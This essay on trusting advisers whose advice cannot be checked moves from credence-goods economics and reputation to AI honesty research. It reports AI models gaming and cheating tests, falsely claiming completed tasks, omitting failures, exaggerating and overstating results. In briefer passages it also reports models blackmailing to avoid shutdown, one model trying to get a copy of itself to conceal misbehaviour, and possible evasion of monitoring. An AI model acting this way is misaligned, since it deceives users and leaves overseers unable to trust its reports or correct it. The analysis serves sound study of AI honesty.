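In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough. Liability worked, though the experiment enforced it perfectly, which no court could do. Verifiability had almost no effect. It should have led sellers to set prices that earned them the same profit on either repair, but they did so only about 4 percent of the time. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had earlier suggested that mechanics hand back the replaced parts, and the researchers acknowledge that their results count against this advice.

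Reputation brought sellers more customers but did not make their repairs more adequate. It reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent of the cases where sellers could overcharge, but buyers still earned less on average than if they had stayed out of the market. One reason is that a buyer who needed only the cheap repair could not discover that the seller would have cheated on the expensive one. Buyers also knew only their own history with each seller. And the number of rounds was fixed at sixteen, so the theory predicted that reputation would have little effect.

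About 27 percent of sellers provided the right repair in every round even with no safeguards, so some people are honest without any incentive. The experiment doesn't test Fong and colleagues' mechanism, because buyers had to decide before the diagnosis whether to trade and could not refuse a particular repair.

### What the principal can do

The water company can sometimes test advice by acting against it. Suppose the adviser's developer earns $5,000 whenever the company replaces a pump on the adviser's recommendation, and would lose future business worth $450,000 if the adviser were caught lying. If a pump that kept running proved that the adviser had lied, the company could deter lying by ignoring about one recommendation in ninety, as long as the adviser couldn't tell which. In practice a surviving pump may only show an honest mistake, so the company would need to ignore more recommendations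 and look for a pattern. An investor could likewise put small sums into a few of the firms that Sarah rejects. This makes sense only where ignoring good advice would do little harm, which rules out leaving a dam unrepaired to test an engineer's honesty.

For larger decisions, a second opinion can expose a lie without the loss that comes from refusing treatment. In Fong and colleagues' version with several experts, a client who hears "treat" sometimes consults another expert, and if the second opinion contradicts the first, the first expert loses all future business. Some lying remains, because nobody would pay for a second opinion if every expert were honest. Making second opinions cheaper brings the market close to full efficiency. Adding experts can make things worse, since each then has less business to lose.

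A client should not let its adviser predict whether it will seek a second opinion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an adviser knows that its client may combine its recommendation with one from a personal AI assistant, and it can often guess what the assistant will recommend. If the client always asks the assistant, the adviser can slant its own advice to compensate. The adviser does worst when it is unsure whether the client will ask, because it has to give the same recommendation in both cases.

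The company should also record which advice could no longer be checked once it was followed. Suppose its adviser has made forty recommendations. Staff could check the outcomes of twenty-five, and twenty-three of those were right. The other fifteen were warnings that the company followed, so staff couldn't tell whether they were right. A score of 92 percent covers only the twenty-five. For each recommendation, staff could write down in advance what would show it to be wrong and whether following it would prevent that evidence from appearing. Some advice falls between these two groups. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) considers an adviser who warns that a project may need intensive work. If the crew takes extra care and the project succeeds, the company still doesn't know whether the care was necessary.

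A large share of untested advice doesn't prove anything, since some dams really are weak. The share becomes suspicious if it grows as the company trusts the adviser more, or if other advisers on similar cases recommend more things the company can check.

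## What training on checkable answers teaches an AI

The advisers in the earlier sections misreport because they gain by it, or neglect questions that earn them nothing. An AI system can give the same false answer about the dam because of what its training rewarded, even if it doesn't weigh any gain.

Developers train such a system by having it answer many questions and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores come from evaluators, who may be people, programs or other AI systems. Suppose the water company's adviser was trained on 1,000 questions about pumps, valves and billing, and the evaluators scored every answer correctly. At least two policies would earn a perfect score: reporting what the adviser believes, and reporting whatever the evaluators would accept. The two policies give different answers only on questions where the evaluators would be wrong,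 and the 1,000 training questions include none of these.

The two policies may give different answers to the dam question. Suppose any engineer who read the inspection records would call the dam sound, but the adviser has inferred from small changes in seepage that the core is eroding. Under the first policy it says "weak", and under the second it says "sound". A strategic adviser would also say "sound", but an adviser following the second policy wants nothing from the board. A longer contract or a threat of dismissal wouldn't change its answer, because it isn't comparing a temptation with a continuation value. The board can't learn from its perfect training score which policy it follows, just as the board can't learn anything from a clean record when q is 1.

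### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

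To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow have worked out that the camera will stop showing the real room. This is *latent knowledge*, which the system has but which doesn't appear in anything people see. Eliciting it means training the system to report it when asked.

The obvious method is to add a second component, the reporter, which can use all the predictor's internal work and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

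- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into terms people use. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

On the training scenes, both give the same answers and so get the same score. If people mislabel even a few scenes, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes.

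A human simulator does more harm when the system uses its answers to choose a plan. A company that asks about one dam might be lucky, but a system that searches thousands of plans for one that gets a good answer can end up with a plan whose faults people can't see. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, since the faults of a sophisticated enough plan might not show up on those either.

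They also consider richer training data and several ways of favouring the direct translator, and argue that none is enough. They set a demanding standard, rejecting a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. In 2021 they hoped to have either made significant progress by the end of 2022 or learned clearly why the problem is hard.

### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of the second possibility in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows connect facts about the world, the AI's decision and the reward. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the AI can see that fact when it answers, and an arrow from a fact to the reward means that the reward depends directly on that fact. A variable is *observable* to someone with immediate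 access to its value, and *latent* otherwise.

Their example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but no instrument records sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can use them to make a good guess at it. But the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't score an answer against a fact they don't have.

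Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it matches the world, and *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most likely. They prove that for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty, if evaluators can tell which answers are true.

When they can't, the effect depends on the kind of mistake they make. Suppose the water company's evaluators wrongly believe that any valve with surface rust will fail, and so mis-score 20 of the 1,000 training questions. An adviser that knows all the answers and reports them earns 980 points, while one that reports what the evaluators would accept earns all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the maximum reward is dishonest. Random mistakes do less damage, because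 if nobody could predict the 20 errors, both policies would average 980 points and honesty would not lower the score.

A developer may do better to leave a question out of training than to score the answers using flawed judgement. If managers mark a maintenance strategy correct because it sounds persuasive, the AI adviser learns to be persuasive.

The main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes at all during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof is short:

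1. Consider two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer the evaluator would accept.
2. In every training situation the evaluator is right, so the same answers serve both goals.
3. An AI that competently pursues the second goal everywhere therefore gets a perfect training score.
4. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and there this AI gives the false answer.
5. If training may produce any AI with a perfect score, it may produce this one.

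The argument depends mostly on the condition in its last step. Friedl and colleagues call a training method *indifferent* between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. This leaves open how often real training produces each kind. The paper also assumes that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. Dropping those assumptions would probably make the problem harder. For example, an AI with no concept matching "sound dam" could not give an honest answer in the paper's sense.

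### What the theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI.

With the same odds and costs for the dam as before, the board can act on a "yes" without being certain, as long as that answer brings the chance of a collapse below 5 percent. Suppose an honest adviser would know whether the dam is sound, and any other adviser would say "yes" because the records look fine. The board then has to be at least about 88 percent sure that training produced an honest adviser. The theorem doesn't determine that probability, which could be 99 percent or 1 percent.

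Studying which policies training tends to produce could narrow this down. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene. But a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has had a lot of practice at predicting what people would say. Neither consideration yields a figure like 88 percent.

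Developers can influence the outcome, though. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they should behave, then on the usual examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This confirms that good behaviour on the training examples doesn't determine what a model has learned. It also means that a developer who learns how such documents work doesn't have to be indifferent in the theorem's sense.

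The other way to tell the two reporters apart is to use evidence from inside the model. Merely giving the reporter access to the predictor's internal work doesn't help, since the human simulator has that access and doesn't use it. But the two reporters compute their answers differently, so an investigator could change the predictor's internal record of where the diamond is without changing the predicted video. Only the direct translator's answer would change. That record would be hard to find in a real model, where it isn't labeled "diamond".

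This kind of evidence matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, now spends more time monitoring them for misbehaviour that doesn't show in what they write.

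### Climbing from easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can also test directly how far honesty extends. Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research suggests testing *easy-to-hard generalisation* by training an AI on problems of difficulty 1 and seeing how it does on problems of difficulty 2, which people can still evaluate. The results would be evidence about how it does on problems of difficulty 3, which people can't evaluate.

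The water company's developer could train its adviser on pumps and valves, then test it on 200 old dams whose owners have since drilled into the core. Suppose engineers who saw only the inspection records would judge 170 of these correctly. An honest adviser and one that simulates the engineers would give the same answers on those 170, so only the other 30 distinguish them. If the honest adviser gets 24 of the 30 right and the simulator gets none, their overall scores are 97 and 85 percent, and someone who saw only the simulator's score might think it decent. The developer should therefore report the results on those 30 separately.

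Passing this test would be real evidence, but more than one kind of adviser can pass it.

| What the adviser reports | Pumps and valves, which staff can check | Old dams, which drilling has checked | This dam, which nobody can check in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it believes | True | True | True |
| What staff would accept | True | False where the records mislead | False if the records mislead |
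| What the best available check would confirm | True | True | False if even that check would miss the fault |
| Whatever serves its own aims | True | True, if it recognises a test | False if a lie pays |

(The table assumes that the adviser's own beliefs are correct.)

The third adviser has no hidden motive. It has learned to satisfy a more careful evaluator, and the developer used that kind of evaluator for the test. Drilling shows the core's current state, so it could miss a fault that develops over thirty years.

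The fourth adviser defeats the method altogether. If it can tell that the 200 dams are a test, it answers truthfully because it wants people to trust it with the next question. Adding intermediate levels of difficulty doesn't help, because people must be able to check every level they use as a test. Carlsmith accepts that the approach fails against an AI that successfully manipulates the evidence about how it will generalise. Before relying on it, a developer would need some other reason to think its system isn't doing this.

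Checkable and uncheckable questions can differ in more than difficulty. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, starts with AI systems that follow instructions on "safe inputs", meaning situations in which an AI could not successfully go rogue, and asks how to get the same good behaviour in situations where it could. The dam question is harder to check than the pump questions, and it also gives an adviser that wants to do harm a better opportunity.

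Early experiments were somewhat encouraging. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studying *weak-to-strong generalisation* trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, and GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the weaker model did. A perfect evaluation simulator would have copied all of the weaker model's mistakes. Those models are long obsolete, and researchers have since studied how far good conduct carries over, as well as ability.

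### How far good conduct has carried over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with older Claude models that had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each misbehaved in three such dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

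| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row, the additional training had the model advise people who faced a temptation, but never face one itself. This reduced its misbehaviour by the same amount as training on 28 times as much material resembling the test. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

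Training directly on cases like the test reduced misbehavior on the test without a matching improvement on the broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model that had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The 200 dams are therefore useful to the water company's developer only while they stay out of training. If the adviser fails and the developer trains it on those dams until it passes, they can no longer test its honesty, which may have improved little.

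These results support the idea that training can carry over to very different situations. The models were trained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have learned about it in advance. But Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct that evaluators could recognise as bad. They did not test whether a model reports what it knows when no evaluator could tell whether it does. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit predictable evaluator mistakes if its other training rewarded that.

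*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has the same limit. AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues chose these ten problems because public benchmarks can measure them. They contrast these problems with eliciting latent knowledge, where success is hard to measure.

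Others close to this work are less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose more obvious methods also failed to generalise. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment because more capable machines work in settings increasingly unlike their training.

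The water company can't run experiments like these itself, but it can ask the developer how the adviser did on dams left out of its training, especially those that would have fooled the people who scored its answers. If the developer has only an overall accuracy figure, the board still won't know which policy the adviser learned.

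## How truthfully AI systems report when checking is hard

An ideal experiment on this question would change only whether anyone can check the answer. Suppose a researcher takes the 200 old dams whose owners have already drilled into the core, and gives an AI adviser the inspection records of each dam twice. One version of the file says that engineers will compare the adviser's answer with the drilling results tomorrow. The other says that nobody can drill before the decision. An adviser that reports what it believes gives the same answers both times, even if some are wrong. If it calls 10 weak dams sound in the first set and 30 in the second, the lack of checking caused the extra 20. (This fails if the adviser recognises the second file as a test.)

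The studies below give rates of misreporting, but none shows how much of it is due to the difficulty of checking. They vary how hard a task is, how easily a user would notice a failure, or what the adviser gains by misleading someone. Many also compare different models rather than one model under two conditions.

A false report has at least three possible explanations. The system may intend to deceive, its training may have rewarded work that looks finished, or it may believe what it reports.

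### Tasks that cannot be done

Impossible tasks are convenient for testing honesty because the researcher knows any claim of success is false. Anthropic gives its models coding tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often they try to cheat the tests that check their code. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, which Bowkis and colleagues cite as a sign that such behaviour gets worse on harder tasks. When the instructions warned against cheating, the rate fell to 12.5 percent.

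This measures cheating rather than lying, since a model can cheat and then admit to it without misleading anyone. The cheating is unlikely to be an honest error, because it is hard to fool a test by accident. The effect of a single warning suggests that Opus 4.7 could often tell cheating from solving the problem, and that by default it treated passing the tests as the goal, as training on test results would teach it to do. But a model that intended to deceive might also behave better after a warning, because the warning suggests that someone is checking.

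According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, Apollo Research tested a near-final version on an impossible programming task. The model falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of whether a model conceals or misrepresents important information.

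Some of those false claims may have been honest mistakes. But GPT-5.5 was more capable than its predecessors, so it should have been better at noticing that a task was impossible. A general intention to deceive should have shown up in the other tests, unless the model recognised them as tests. A trained tendency to report success seems the most likely explanation, although OpenAI's short description of the task isn't enough to confirm it.

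How much a 29 percent rate matters depends on how many of the tasks are impossible. Suppose an adviser completes every task that can be done and falsely claims success on 29 percent of those that can't. If one task in ten is impossible, 3 percent of its claims of success are false. If half are impossible, 22 percent are. The water company's twenty questions all had answers that the adviser could find, so its record on them doesn't measure this rate. The inspection records may not show whether the dam will stand, and if they don't, the honest answer is that the adviser can't tell from them.

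The rates are much lower in real work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. OpenAI gave making up research results as one example of this behavior, and partly blamed "overeagerness to complete the task." Such a low overall rate is compatible with a high rate of lying about impossible tasks. If one task in a hundred were impossible and a model lied about 29 percent of those, it would lie in about one task in 345.

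### Failures that the user would miss

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains the study closest to the ideal experiment. Researchers took records of coding sessions that had partly failed and asked the model to summarise its work. In some sessions the tests didn't pass, and in others a requested feature was missing or the model had made a design decision without approval. The user would probably not have noticed these failures. The researchers never asked whether anything had gone wrong, and sometimes they began by praising the work.

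Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7 percent of the time, while Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, left them out 27.6 percent of the time. The study has no matching set of failures that the user would have noticed anyway, so 27.6 percent could be the rate at which Mythos Preview leaves out failures of any kind. The researchers also wrote the sessions into the model's history in advance and kept them shorter than many of the real sessions in which this problem occurs.

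Two other tests in the same document help separate the explanations. In one, the model had to analyse data using existing code that mishandled bad measurements, for example by counting them as zeros. The most common failure was to notice the problem and report the resulting numbers anyway, which rules out honest error. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this, while Opus 4.8 never did it. In the other test, the model had to trace a value through several files, one of which silently capped it. Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer 25 percent of the time because it guessed instead of reading the code, while Opus 4.8 was always right. Guessing calls for more care rather than more candour, since the model may believe its answer.

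Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports continued improvement in most respects. In about 3,200 simulated investigations, which included checks for false claims of completion, Opus 5 generally misled users no more often than earlier models did. But Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, its accuracy was 11 percent higher than that of Opus 4.8 and its rate of false answers was 6 percent higher, because it declined to answer less often. A client who counted only correct answers would miss the increase in false ones.

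More worryingly, better scores could also mean that models have learned to evade detection. For this reason, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, wrote after testing GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less. The incidents OpenAI had disclosed included the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic believes its tests are quite unlike the training data for Opus 4.8, which makes real improvement more plausible for that model. But METR argues that ordinary testing before release cannot rule out evasion, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

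### When the adviser wants a different decision

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turned Crawford and Sobel's model of advice into a test for language models. The AI adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, which could be a score for the dam's condition, and sends one message to a principal, who then tries to pick the true number. The adviser earns most if the principal's pick is too high by an amount b. If the true score is 0.40 and b is 0.12, the adviser earns most when the principal picks 0.52.

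In theory, when b is 0.12, such an adviser can credibly report only whether the true score is below or above 0.26. The principal then picks the middle of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. If the true score is exactly 0.26, the adviser's preferred pick is 0.38, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers 0.63 when the score is higher and 0.13 when it is lower, so it has no reason to misreport the range.

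The researchers collected 39,569 messages from eight models. In the main comparison, the instructions were neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. The table shows how much of the information about the true number got through, where 1 is all of it and 0 is none.

| Adviser's bias b | Ranges it can credibly report | Information in theory | Information from the models |
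|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

(The last column leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.)

The models conveyed far more information than the theory allows, but they typically stated the true number plus b. The wording of the instructions made almost no difference. The models could see the true number, so honest error can't explain the exaggeration.

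Whether the exaggeration does any harm depends on the principal. The researchers simulated one by fitting a formula to messages paired with the true numbers, so it learned to subtract the exaggeration. With that principal, an adviser with b at 0.12 loses 0.0144 on average by revealing everything and would lose 0.0496 by reporting only a range. Honesty was therefore also in the adviser's interest, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what these models would do if vagueness led to a smaller loss.

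A principal who believed the message would pick 0.52, which is what the adviser wants. Adding b is the best lie to tell a trusting principal, but it gains the adviser nothing if the principal has seen the truth behind many earlier messages. The board has seen the truth about pumps but not about dams, so it wouldn't know how much to subtract. The models may also have meant the number as a recommendation, in which case it wasn't a lie. A researcher could find out by asking them afterwards what the true number was.

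The models differed mainly in how well they could use a hint. When told how many ranges the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99 percent of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often, and the four models that don't reason before answering never did. The better models could evidently be vague in the way the theory recommends, but only did so when prompted. In the Confidence Game, where the user could not undo an exaggeration, a model told to maximise its fees bluffed on most hard tasks.

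### Research that looks better than it is

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The people who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

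A rejected study may still be sincere, so the work of Kirgis and colleagues is evidence about quality more than honesty. Epoch AI's finding is more relevant to honesty, but three explanations remain possible: the models may have misread noisy experiments, learned that research papers present strong results, or been trying to look successful. Comparing each write-up with the model's own experiment logs would help. A model that logged a result as weak and then described it as strong was not making an honest mistake. In both studies, somebody already knew enough to judge the work, but a developer using AI for new research often won't.

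In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and found that evaluators with limited time became more likely to accept wrong answers, although the models had not become better at the tasks. Those models are long obsolete, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure to affect AI-generated research. Training on approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

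Suppose a system's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They find 45 errors and miss 55. Training then removes 90 percent of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, so reviewers find 9 errors and miss 46. Measured by the errors reviewers find, the system's record has improved by 80 percent, but the number they miss has fallen by only 16 percent, and this can happen without any intention to deceive.

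### Separating intent, training and error

People are quick to see intent in a false report. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimp Nim and saw that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, add control conditions and state what a more mundane explanation would predict. For a false claim to have finished a task, the three explanations predict roughly the following:

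| What the researcher changes | Intent to deceive | Trained to look finished | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will check the claim | Fewer false claims | Fewer, if the system can tell what the check would catch | No change |
| The system gains more from being believed | More false claims | No change | No change |
| The system gets more time to examine the task | Little change | Little change | Fewer false claims |
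| Someone later asks a neutral question about the work | Perhaps the same lie | Probably the truth | The same false claim |

Even the ideal experiment with the 200 dams covers only the first row. If the adviser gave more false answers when nobody could check, that would be evidence against honest error, but it wouldn't show whether the adviser was deliberately deceiving the board or had learned to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept. To tell those two apart, the researcher would also have to vary what the adviser gains.

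Definitions of deception that leave out intent don't distinguish deliberate lies from trained habits. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts a message as deceptive if it gives someone a belief that differs from the system's own and leads them to act to the system's benefit. A developer who finds that a message meets this definition still doesn't know whether changing the system's incentives would help.

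Anthropic studied Opus 5 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. When the model invented facts, the descriptions sometimes showed that it represented them as fabrications, which would rule out honest error in those cases.

In another case, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count one receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions of its internal activity included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. If the descriptions are accurate, the model left the overlap out because of how it expected someone to score the work. Training would explain that better than a wish to mislead the user would. Anthropic looked mostly at an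 early version of Opus 5, and at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so these cases are not evidence of how often this happens.

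## Whether an AI adviser has a future to lose

Under the honesty condition, an adviser resists a lie only if it would lose enough future trust by being exposed. It is fairly clear who would lose that trust when the adviser is a human engineer, but not when it is an AI system. The conversation in which the water company's adviser said "yes" about the dam ended the same afternoon. The developer will probably have replaced the model used in that conversation long before the dam could fail, but may still be selling the model's successors under the same brand.

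Reputation can discipline an adviser only under four conditions:

- Its identity lasts until the lie might come out.
- Principals remember what it did. One client with a long memory is enough, and so are many strangers who read the same public record, which Arghal and colleagues treat as equivalent.
- It values what future trust would bring.
- Anyone who discovers the lie can trace it to that adviser.

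| Possible bearer of the reputation | Lasts until a lie comes out? | Can clients remember it? | Values future trust? | Can clients trace a lie to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single conversation | Rarely, since most end within hours | Only as a transcript | It gains nothing once it ends | Yes, if someone kept the transcript |
| A model version | For months, seldom for many years | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the records name the version |
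| A model family | Often | Yes, though its versions may behave differently | Only if each version cares about its successors | Usually |
| The developer | Usually | Yes | Yes, because trust brings revenue | Yes, though it can blame one faulty version |

The developer comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but it didn't write the answer about the dam. That answer came from the conversation, which has nothing to lose by it.

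### Replacement and retraining

Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance of replacing its current model version in any month. A version that would otherwise have a monthly δ of 0.99 then has an effective δ of 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, because it benefits from next month's trust only if it is still in service. If trust is worth 1 a month, its continuation value falls from 99 to about 8. The chance that the version is still in service after five years is 0.2 percent, so if the dam collapsed in its sixth year, the version would almost certainly have been replaced already and would lose nothing.

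A known replacement date is worse, because an adviser that learns on Thursday that a new model will take over on Friday has a continuation value of zero, however patient it is. Economists call this the last-period problem. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) avoids the problem by assuming that members of an online community don't know in advance when they will leave. A developer can't easily hide the replacement date from its models, because customers need notice of a change. Anthropic's public *Model deprecations* page lists current and recently retired models, and an AI system with web access could read it.

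Retraining may also count as a last period, depending on what the adviser values. An adviser that only wants people to keep using it can expect to benefit from today's trust after retraining. But one with another aim that retraining would remove has little reason to protect trust that will pass to an adviser with different aims.

### Starting again under a new name

Friedman and Resnick study people who escape a bad reputation by changing their names. One woman invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups with new stories.

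In Friedman and Resnick's model, members of a community meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A member who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When names are permanent, members can punish known cheaters, and nearly everyone cooperates. When new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer, so established members have to treat newcomers badly enough to make a fresh start unattractive. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying one's dues". If 10 percent of members leave each period, treating newcomers this way lowers the average gain from 1 to about 0.95. They prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

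An AI model's developer chooses its name. A 25 percent chance of losing $450,000 of future business with the water company would deter the developer from a lie about the dam that would earn it $100,000. But if it could relaunch the same model under another name next year for $50,000, its expected loss would fall from $112,500 to about $11,000. According to Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, if a seller's cheating always comes out, a new name must cost more than e/δ to deter it, where e is what the seller saves by cheating and δ is the discount factor.

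A developer can also keep the name and announce that it has retrained the model. This may be a reasonable response to an honest mistake, but it weakens the deterrent to cheating. Rietz, who has studied corporate reputation in theory and in experiments, says in Business Record's *University Research* that a chance to reform a reputation makes cheating more likely.

Friedman and Resnick consider charging newcomers an entry fee, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poorer honest members. They prefer to have an intermediary issue each person a single identifier per community, using encryption to hide who holds which one. More simply, a client of an AI developer could ask for a contract that requires the developer to disclose which model is behind the product and what other names it has had.

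### A brand that outlasts its models

Firms have long faced a similar problem with people. *Corporate culture and economic theory* (Kreps, 1990) proposes an explanation for why customers trust a firm whose managers come and go. *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016) explains that the theory treats the firm as an intangible name, and customers trust it because each in a series of short-lived decision makers has a stake in keeping that name good.

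An online summary, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), gives a numerical example of the idea. Each seller is in business for one period. If a customer trusts him, he earns 1 by honouring that trust and 2 by abusing it, so he abuses it. Suppose instead that he must first buy the firm's name at a price p, and can resell it for p only if he hasn't damaged it. Honouring trust still earns him 1, but abusing it earns him 2 − p, so he is honest whenever p is above 1. The resale price gives him something to lose even though he is about to leave. But the name is valuable only because people expect its owners to behave well. If customers expected abuse, the name would be worth nothing and nobody would protect it.

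A good name also doesn't guarantee a good owner. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, shows that when customers can't see a name change hands, there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, finds that customers may go on trusting a name even when they see it change hands. Deb's case is closer to AI, where clients usually know that a new model has taken over the brand.

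But a retiring model has no name to sell, because the developer owns the brand and keeps its value. A better comparison is the car factory in Tirole's (1993) *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. A buyer doesn't know which worker built the car, so they judge only the manufacturer. The worker takes care because the manufacturer may dismiss them for bad work. For this to work, the manufacturer must see at least some of what each worker does. Otherwise, the workers would have no incentive to protect its name.

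An AI developer's fear of losing customers can affect the model only through what the developer does, such as training, monitoring or withdrawing it. These measures may achieve little on the dam question, since the developer can't check the answer either. A threat of withdrawal works only on a model that tries to avoid being withdrawn. The developer's commercial interest also extends only to preventing lies that customers will discover, which excludes the most dangerous ones.

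Tirole also shows how new members of a group can suffer for the corruption of older ones. If outsiders can't see individual records clearly, they distrust the newcomers too. The newcomers then gain little from honesty, so they become corrupt as well, and the suspicion outlasts the original offenders. Likewise, after a scandal, an AI brand's next model would have less trust to lose.

### Ten thousand copies

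A developer can run many copies of one model at once, which seems to make lying much riskier. If 10,000 copies tell the same lie and each lie independently has a 0.001 chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995 percent.

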